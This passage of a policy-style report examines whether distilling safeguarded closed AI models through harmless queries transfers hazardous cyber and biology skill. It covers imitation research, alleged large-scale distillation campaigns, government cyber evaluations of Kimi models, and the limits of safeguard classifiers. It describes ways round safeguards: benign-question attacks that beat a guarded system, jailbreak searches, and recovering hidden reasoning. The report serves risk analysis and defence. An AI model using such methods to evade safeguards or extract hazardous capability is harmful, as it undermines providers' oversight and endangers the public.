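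Whether the training data mainly helps defenders or attackers depends on the task. Data on repairing software mostly helps defenders, though an agent has to understand a flaw to repair it. Paid security testers routinely try to take control of a computer from an ordinary account, but intruders need to do this too. The CTF-Dojo paper acknowledges that its method lowers the technical barrier to training capable agents for attackers as well as defenders.

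Restricting such data would hurt defenders, and it would do less to stop attackers than it might seem, because the contests are public and open models can already produce many of the trajectories. The case for restriction is stronger for trajectories that show agents turning flaws into complete attacks, because the open student models in these studies still did badly at this task and defenders have less need for complete attacks.

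## Whether the student can become more dangerous than its teacher

In the hacking contests, the Cyber-Zero student slightly outscored its teacher, the open model DeepSeek-V3. If a student of a safeguarded closed model could do the same, the teacher's ability would not limit how dangerous the student could become. But "beating the teacher" can mean four different things, and the evidence differs for each.

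### Four ways to beat a teacher

In the strongest sense, a student is more dangerous than its teacher if it can do more than the teacher can when nothing makes the teacher refuse. No student in the chemistry study is known to have done this. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both teacher and reference, the best student closed only 39 percent of the gap.

A student can beat its teacher much more easily when the teacher's safeguards are on, because a refusal is useless to an attacker. The guarded demonstration system in the chemistry study refused 99.92 percent of the harmless questions that Kaunismaa and colleagues first sent it, so any open model that attempted an answer would have beaten it on those. An open model without distillation would also beat a refusal, so this comparison can't show that distillation worked.

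A student can also beat an older closed model, as one did on some of the chemistry tasks. It can also beat its own teacher on only some kinds of task. For example, the Cyber-Zero student beat its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, on the university-level challenges but lost to it on the professional ones.

| Claim | Hazardous fields | Harmless fields |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the teacher's true ability | Not shown in chemistry or biology; a small overall lead in hacking contests | Shown in chess, and where the student was stronger from the start |
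| Beats the teacher as served | Yes, but an untrained open model does too | Rarely matters, because the teacher seldom refuses |
| Beats an older closed model | Some chemistry tasks | Shown in programming contests |
| Beats the teacher on one kind of task | Some hacking challenges | Shown in programming contests |

Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that if a closed model is far above some dangerous level of ability, a student could reach that level while remaining well behind its teacher.

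### Why imitation should stop at the teacher

Supervised fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's text, including its mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that this sets a ceiling under simple assumptions. Suppose k teachers answer the same kinds of questions equally often, and the student has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The student's probability for each answer is then the average of the teachers' probabilities, so:

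Student's expected score = (score of teacher 1 + … + score of teacher k) / k

If the student's performance is an average of its teachers' performance, it can't beat the best teacher, and with only one teacher it can only match it. Beating the best teacher requires breaking that assumption, for instance by changing which answers the student trains on or how it picks an answer.

Early imitation models did not come close to matching their teachers' capabilities. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before the imitation training, and sometimes worse. They had learned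 to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and raters without expertise missed the errors. Starting from a larger open model helped far more than training on more conversations.

Imitating a model on a narrow task worked much better than copying it broadly, which failed. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question, its accuracy on that type rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. A malicious group that wants one skill is closer to this narrow case.

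Two later changes make the 2023 result a poor guide to current students. Students now learn a method as well as a style from reasoning traces, and today's open models start with much more knowledge. The chemistry study also found gains that style alone could not explain. Distilled students can still be weak on facts, though. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that distilling into a 1-billion-parameter student late in its original training favoured reasoning at the expense of recall, even with larger teachers that knew more facts. A modified method improved both reasoning and recall.

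### Keeping only the answers that pass a check

A student trained only on its teacher's correct answers can learn to be right more often than the teacher, even if the teacher is usually wrong. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob et al., 2024) demonstrated this with a model trained to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space. The model's first answer was accurate to within 1 percent on 20.2 percent of problems. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate on 60.4 percent of problems. The model couldn't pick out the accurate candidates itself, since the one it ranked highest was accurate on only 19.2 percent of problems.

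Students trained on this model's unfiltered answers did worse than the model itself, but some students trained on filtered answers did better, even with an imperfect filter. Let a be the share of the teacher's answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the check keeps, and w the share of wrong answers that it keeps by mistake. Then:

Share right after checking = a × k / [a × k + (1 − a) × w]

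If a teacher is right 40 percent of the time, a perfect check leaves only right answers. A check that keeps every right answer but also half of the wrong ones raises the share of right answers to 57 percent (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3)). Feng and colleagues proved that in a simple two-way classification problem with unlimited data, the student becomes perfect if right answers outnumber wrong ones after checking, and gets every answer wrong if they don't. Real tasks have no such sharp threshold. Feng and colleagues also found that Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting training summaries from Llama 2's output, so a stronger model isn't always a better checker.

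Later work on agents suggests that skipping the check can make the student worse. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter student's scores on three tests fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points after it trained on a larger model's software engineering trajectories, including failed and unfinished ones. The researchers did not test a filtered version, but they expect filtering to recover some of the loss. In mathematics, by contrast, wrong traces did little harm. One possible reason for the difference is that a student far behind its teacher can learn from flawed work, while a student close to its teacher needs examples better than its own work.

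In security, the largest Gemma student improved after training on its own successful repairs. It therefore outperformed its teacher, which was effectively an earlier copy of itself, but the task was defensive.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three sources each answer 70 percent of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3 percent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1 percent. A majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time, 8.4 percentage points more often than any one source.

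This gain depends entirely on where the mistakes fall:

| Pattern of mistakes | Majority right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 78.4% |
| All three copy one answer on 60% of questions, independent on the rest | 73.4% |
| All three always fail together | 70.0% |
| Mistakes always come in pairs | 55.0% |

In the last row, two of the three sources are wrong on 45 percent of questions, and all three are right on the rest. Each source is still right 70 percent of the time, but voting is less accurate than using a single source.

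A student trained on many sources can take this vote automatically, because it learns how often the sources give each answer, and its most probable answer is the one they gave most often. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on human chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when they almost always played their most probable move. When they chose moves in proportion to the learned probabilities, the advantage disappeared.

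Weak players often blunder, but in different ways, so a good move tends to get the most votes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors, but that random errors don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. By their measure, this group's moves also varied the least. They caution that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions human experts could not.

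*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect with invented facts. Each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20 percent of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, yet a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The mistakes were independent by design, and the paper notes that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

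AI models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models. Chen gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 2026). All of them failed on the same 5.2 percent, so a vote among the models could not have solved those problems. That is only 17 problems, but it is more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On graduate science questions without answer options, the models all failed on 12.7 percent.

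A vote among several models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time.

An attacker with a single closed teacher can still average out its random errors by asking each question repeatedly and training the student on the most common answer. The student would then beat the teacher's typical answer but not its true ability, because anyone with access to the teacher could also ask repeatedly and take the most common answer.

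### Combining several teachers

Teachers with different strengths can produce a student that is better overall than any of them, even if it never beats any teacher in that teacher's specialty. The student only has to learn which kind of answer fits which kind of question. In the simulation by Abreu and colleagues, the student surpassed its teachers overall when experts mostly wrote about what they knew, because reliable answers then dominated the training data for each topic.

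AI developers already use this method to merge their own models. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes distilling seven specialists into one general student. The training used the probabilities that the teachers assigned to the student's words, and customers of closed models usually can't see those probabilities. But text alone may be enough. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student recovered about 95 to 98 percent of the ability of specialists its own size, and plain fine-tuning on text worked about as well as the methods that used probabilities.

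When the teachers were larger, 8-billion-parameter specialists, a student trained by plain fine-tuning recovered 99.3 percent of their ability on one group of agent tasks, but its losses on unrelated tasks grew from 5.4 to 14.8 points. An attacker who wants one skill might accept that loss, but a dangerous project usually needs several, and a student that forgets some skills while learning others may be less useful than its best score suggests.

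### Reinforcement learning after distillation

In reinforcement learning, the task determines the score, so an answer can score highly even if the teacher would never have found it. The best example is a 14-billion-parameter student that Nvidia distilled from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and then trained further. The table gives the percentages reported in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

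| Test | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 76.0 | 77.0 | 85.0 |

The student outperformed a teacher nearly fifty times its size in programming contests, where a computer can check each answer by running it, but it remained far behind on science and general knowledge. This is partly because the researchers had separate training stages for mathematics, code and software repair but none for science. Another reason is that practice with a score can't easily give a small model facts it never learned.

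A teacher can still help a student that is also learning from its own attempts. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) used the teacher's preferences to shape the student's reinforcement learning. This raised a 4-billion-parameter student's programming score from 44.5 to 56.0 percent, about three points more than either distillation or reinforcement learning achieved alone.

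### Students that know more than their supervisor

A student that starts out stronger than its teacher can treat the teacher's answers as a rough indication of the task and then do it better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by having small models label examples and training much larger ones on the labels. They measured PGR from a different starting point:

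PGR = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

A positive PGR means the student outscored its supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75, and a student trained on correct labels 90, the student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 50 percent.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about 50 percent of the gap between that model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 percent. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the figure was usually only about 10 percent. Burns and colleagues explain that the labels bring out what the strong model already knows rather than teaching it anything new. The student also began to copy the supervisor's mistakes when training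 went on too long, though larger students copied fewer of them.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports these limits with theory, showing that the student's result depends on the quality of the weak supervisor, and recommends against excessive training. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) reduces the reliance on imitation by having the student propose several answers and the teacher rank them. Students trained with this method, which still includes some direct imitation, beat their teachers in four cases, by up to 20.3 percent.

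A model's test scores also don't always predict how well it teaches. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), traces from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to teach produced better students overall than traces from far larger models.

A strong open model may have hazardous abilities that a modest amount of imperfect training could bring out. If so, the closed teacher's score on a hazardous test is a poor upper bound on the student's score. But this training can't supply crucial knowledge that neither model has.

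### Where checking is cheap and where it needs a laboratory

Filtering and reinforcement learning both depend on knowing whether an answer works. In much of cyber, a computer can check this in seconds or minutes by running the attempt against a copy of the target software. An attacker can then collect the student's rare successes and repeatedly train the student on them, so it could surpass its teacher at these tasks. I would therefore not treat a closed model's cyber ability as an upper bound on that of its students.

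Checks that are easy to run cover only part of an attack. They can show that an input crashes a program, but not that an intruder would stay unnoticed in a company's network. Testing an attack on industrial machinery may require the machinery or a good replica. A student is therefore more likely to overtake its teacher at finding and exploiting flaws in ordinary software than at carrying out a whole intrusion.

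In much of biology, the only reliable way to check an answer is an experiment that takes days or weeks and needs materials, equipment and skill. Software can check some details, such as whether a DNA sequence codes for a given protein, but passing such a check doesn't show that a laboratory procedure will work. An actor who could run hundreds of experiments could in principle use the results to train a student past its teacher, but would already have much of the expertise the student was supposed to provide.

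A language model can judge procedures far more cheaply, but its own knowledge limits how accurate its judgments are. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given, and underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers they didn't know as wrong. A student trained against such a judge could learn the judge's mistakes.

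Filtering answers with a judge that misses half of all mistakes, like the better one in the chemistry study, would raise the share of correct answers from 40 percent to only about 57 percent, even if the judge never rejected a correct one. The mistakes that got through would also tend to be subtle. Using several models as judges doesn't solve this, because they were trained on much of the same public text and probably lack the same unwritten laboratory knowledge.

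In biology, a student model will therefore probably stay below its teacher's true ability unless its makers can test its answers in a laboratory. This makes the closed model's score without safeguards a reasonable rough upper bound on the student's score, at least when the student starts out weaker. The bound rises with each better closed model, and nobody has measured how close a student can get to it in biology.

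## What large-scale copying by AI companies shows about hazardous skill

The experiments described so far were small studies of what student models learn. In 2026, American AI companies and US government agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling closed models without permission on a far larger scale. These developers publish the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can test what the alleged students can do. The accusers have disclosed a good deal about how much text the developers collected, but hardly anything directly about biology or hacking.

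### What the providers reported

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to the disclosure, DeepSeek targeted Claude's reasoning and also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that use tools. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and concentrated on coding agents and tool use.

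Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check this without the logs, but Anthropic gave a more specific basis for its claims than OpenAI later did.

According to Asia Times, Anthropic told two US senators in a June letter that Alibaba had generated over 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covered five campaigns. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, puts the total at almost 200 million exchanges, including 151 million from May to July that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. That period overlaps with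 the one in the letter, so the two Alibaba figures shouldn't be added together.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a much smaller operation with a more valuable target: the full reasoning of OpenAI's models, which is normally hidden. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons".

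### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to develop it. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes the post. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios still supported legitimate distillation, which he called vital to open innovation, and that the administration backed open-weight models in the same week.

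In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI widened the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Z.AI helped write the open-weight risk framework discussed earlier. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They state that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but they give no figure.

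OpenAI's account does little to support the accusation over K3. The July activity peaked more than a week after K3 came out, so most of it can't have helped train that model. Moonshot could have used the material for K3.1 Pro, which it released in October, but OpenAI's disclosure doesn't establish that it did.

The agencies write in their advisory that DeepSeek drew on twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later, including Claude 3.7 in February and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models with similar names, such as R1-0528 and V3.1, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested. Even so, the list can't support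 the claim that the original R1 owed its abilities to the newer US models.

### Replies and doubts

China's government has denied the accusations. Its embassy called an earlier White House claim "pure slander", according to the full headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, the Ministry of Commerce replied that the charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai also treats distillation as accepted industry practice. It is, but that doesn't answer the complaint, which is about disguised accounts and broken terms of use. Moonshot did not respond when CyberScoop asked about the K3 accusation.

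The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that wants the US to protect its lead, mostly agrees with the accusers but has some doubts. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), it cautions that the providers' exchange counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also acknowledges that Chinese engineering has produced real gains, and that benchmark scores alone can't separate these from gains due to distillation.

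Researchers outside the companies have provided some support for the claim of copying. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions who found a way to recover hidden reasoning from closed models. Their work suggested that Moonshot may have done the same, and it also implicated Z.AI's GLM-5.2. If they are right, the claim no longer depends entirely on the word of competitors and governments, though their findings would not establish what the student models learned.

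### What the companies were trying to copy

The advisory lists no biology, chemistry or offensive security skills for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax or StepFun. Moonshot's list covers software engineering, mathematics and training methods. DeepSeek's includes legal work, writing, question answering and agents, and Alibaba's includes customer service dialogue. One would expect a company to want these skills for a commercial product.

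These lists don't mention hazardous subjects, but that is only weak evidence that the companies didn't collect material on them. A broad collection of programming requests could include some security work even if nobody listed it as a target. Anthropic's September report puts distillation, cyber operations and biological misuse in separate categories, but a case filed under distillation could still contain security questions. The lists may also miss small efforts. Anthropic describes massive volume concentrated in a few areas as a hallmark of distillation, and a group that needed only a few thousand answers about one subject might not show that pattern.

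The size of a campaign is also a poor guide to how much the student learned. A coding agent can take dozens of exchanges to finish one task, so 13 million exchanges may contain far fewer complete trajectories. Some of the traffic may not have been for training at all, because the agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development. Researchers have substantially improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 reasoning traces, so OpenAI's 16,000 requests could have taught a student a lot, even though they are far fewer than Anthropic's millions. If the July operation recovered full traces, each was probably much more useful for training than an ordinary reply.

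These campaigns provide almost no evidence about biology. In the chemistry study, training on another branch of chemistry closed only about a tenth of the gap, and coding is even further from laboratory work.

Cyber skill is much closer to what the companies were copying. CAISI's comparison of several models shows that scores for repairing software and for attacking it can rise together. All figures are percentages.

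| Model | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Cybench (hacking contests) | CVE-Bench (attacks on publicly known flaws) | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.4 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 44.6 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.8 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 89.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 42.6 | 49.5 | 42.2 | 85.5 |
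| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 90.2 |

DeepSeek's scores for repairing software and for hacking contests both more than doubled from R1 to V3.1, while its broad knowledge barely changed. A company that copied only ordinary programming skill could therefore end up with a better hacking model. But the two skills are only loosely related. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was worse than V3.1 at repairing software but better at both hacking tests, and GPT-5 far outscored Claude Opus 4 on Cybench despite being slightly worse at repairs. The table also can't show where DeepSeek's improvement came from.

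### Kimi K3 in government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested K3 a week after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for cyber, and with the leading US models. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Another, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step path through it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

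| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 improved modestly on GLM-5.2, closing 15 percent of the gap to the US models on ExploitBench ((32.2 − 24.4) / (76.2 − 24.4)) and 34 percent in the simulated network. These aren't PGR figures for distillation, because GLM-5.2 is a different company's model. Calculating PGR would require K3's score before it trained on any copied text, which only Moonshot could measure.

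K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes switched off the US models' external safeguards for the comparison, so the gap between the publicly available versions was smaller than the table shows.

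The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as an explanation for this pattern. K3 was close to the leading models on general tests. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but few attacks. A model trained on it would be strong in general but weak at exploits.

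This hypothesis is reasonable, but K3's scores support it less strongly than The Decoder implies, because a company that copied nothing and trained hard on commercial programming would produce the same pattern. The hypothesis also depends on a student model needing to see attacks to learn them, whereas the chemistry study found that harmless answers from a nearby field can help with harmful tasks. If blocked answers did hold K3 back, that is evidence that safeguards limit what copying can transfer, and evidence against the idea that large-scale copying transfers all of a teacher model's hazardous skill.

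### Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 percent. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but K3.1 Pro still did better than K3.

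The UK institute published its own results on 8 December in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The report describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for each network.

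| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small company network with antivirus software, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 completed, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 completed, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced: attacker starts outside with no passwords | 1 of 10 completed | None completed, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: no planted route and no known weakness | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

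The result can't be much more precise than "comparable" with so few attempts, since three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Both models failed on the third network, which shows only that it was too hard for either. The tests also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI did not test exploit development, where K3 had been weakest. K3.1 Pro may still be far behind in that area, which would be consistent with The Decoder's explanation.

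The institute ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot served it. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. This supports Anthropic's warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but separate evidence is needed for its claim that the dangerous ability came from the teacher.

Moonshot AI's own explanation for the improvement, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, is that the model is K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. If both this and the account of the removed data are accurate, the model became better at attacking networks while Moonshot was trying to keep cyber material out. General training in using a computer, planning and recovering from errors could plausibly have caused this, particularly since K3 already had considerable cyber skill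 for such training to bring out.

If general agent training can raise hacking ability, agent skill copied from Claude can too, even when none of the copied answers concerns security. Moonshot's explanation would then be less of an alternative to distillation than it first seems. Reinforcement learning can also depend on a closed model. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers, and that distillers sometimes want the teacher model to generate tens of thousands of tasks for a student model to practise on.

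### Why the lag fits both explanations

The UK's AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model with similar scores and comparing release dates. In July, it found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short cyber tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer network attacks. These results gave the range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the seven-month figure less certain because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

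K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag has broadly held. Its weights followed in November, so anyone who wanted to run it privately had to wait slightly longer. In July, AISI couldn't tell whether open models would reproduce the unusually large jumps that closed models made in the spring. An open model now has, at least on simulated networks. Closed models have also advanced. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten AISI's hardest network.

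Distillation would produce a lag of several months, because the student's developer has to wait for the teacher's release, collect its answers, train on them and test the result. The lag also shrank while the reported campaigns grew from 16 million exchanges to almost 200 million. But a company working independently with fewer advanced chips would also tend to reach the same level some months late. It could learn from published research and from what rivals had shown to be possible, and better training methods could shorten the delay without any copying.

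A simple piece of probability shows why the timing can't decide between these explanations:

Odds of copying after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if copying drove the gain / chance of the evidence if it didn't)

If a lag of four to seven months is 80 percent likely under either explanation, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. K3's uneven scores and K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement also do little to distinguish the explanations, since each is fairly likely under both. Both explanations can also be true, since Moonshot may have copied a great deal from Fable and still developed most of its models' hacking ability through its own training.

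### Evidence that would separate them

The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data and compare the cyber scores. Moonshot evidently has the means to do this, since its comparison of 90.5 and 81.0 percent is a similar test for cyber-related data, but it has little reason to test text it is accused of taking. The closest published experiment is the CyberForge comparison of closed and open teachers. A similar experiment that trained models on ordinary programming trajectories and tested them on attacks would show how much cyber skill copying harmless data can transfer.

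Anthropic and OpenAI could provide more evidence without help from the accused companies by reporting what share of the requests in each campaign concerned biology or security, and how many of those their safeguards refused. These figures would show what hazardous material the student models could have learned from, though not whether they did. They would also test The Decoder's claim that offensive answers were scarce in the copied data.

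Shared mistakes are another possible clue. If K3.1 Pro failed security tasks in the same unusual ways as Claude, that would suggest it had learned from Claude. But unrelated models often make the same mistakes, so the overlap with Claude would need to be clearly greater than with other models of similar strength. Hidden marks in a provider's outputs could be more conclusive, if they were still detectable in a model trained on those outputs.

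Dated copies of a student model from different points in its training would also help. If its hacking score jumped just after its developer added text from a new teacher, and not during reinforcement learning, copying would be the more likely cause. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, so MiniMax's records might show such a jump clearly. For biology, researchers would first need to measure how much hazardous skill the alleged students have, because the government evaluations of K3 and K3.1 Pro covered only cyber.

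## Whether filters, verified access and monitoring can stop the collection of training data

Anyone who distills a closed model has to collect its answers first, which gives the provider several chances to interfere. Filters can block individual exchanges, identity checks can restrict the most capable biology and cyber functions to verified users, and monitoring can reveal groups of accounts that are gathering training data. Providers built the filters and identity checks mainly to stop people from using dangerous answers directly, so these measures are less effective against someone who collects only harmless answers as training data.

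### Filters that judge one exchange

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds a classifier to screen requests and answers. With advice from experts, staff write rules about what to block and allow, then produce training examples from the rules and train the classifier on them. They also set it to block some questions that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

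Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. If one of them flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions overall, but the rate can be much higher for a small group of users. If 2 percent of sessions concerned biology and the classifier flagged every one, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points, yet biologists could hardly use the model. The situation in June was close to this, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions at first. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent.

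Safeguards now seem to hinder science as a whole only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards. On a test of scientific research by agents, the guarded version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The test covers science broadly, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards would hinder a virologist.

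Published results on robustness are also fairly good. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, and found none. In a test by another company, Fable 5 answered no harmful single-message cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial, and Anthropic concedes that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its outside testers combined.

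These results have little bearing on distillation, because a person who asks harmless questions does not need a jailbreak. In the chemistry study, an adapted version of the attack worked even against a guarded system that had resisted jailbreaks. The distillation classifier is more relevant, but Anthropic's launch announcement gives no detection rate for it.

Falling back to a weaker model also obstructs data collection less than refusing would. Opus has safeguards against plainly dangerous requests, but it answers harmless ones and is a strong teacher. The best student model in the chemistry study was trained on outputs from Claude 4 Opus, a much older model.

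### Blocking a harmless field

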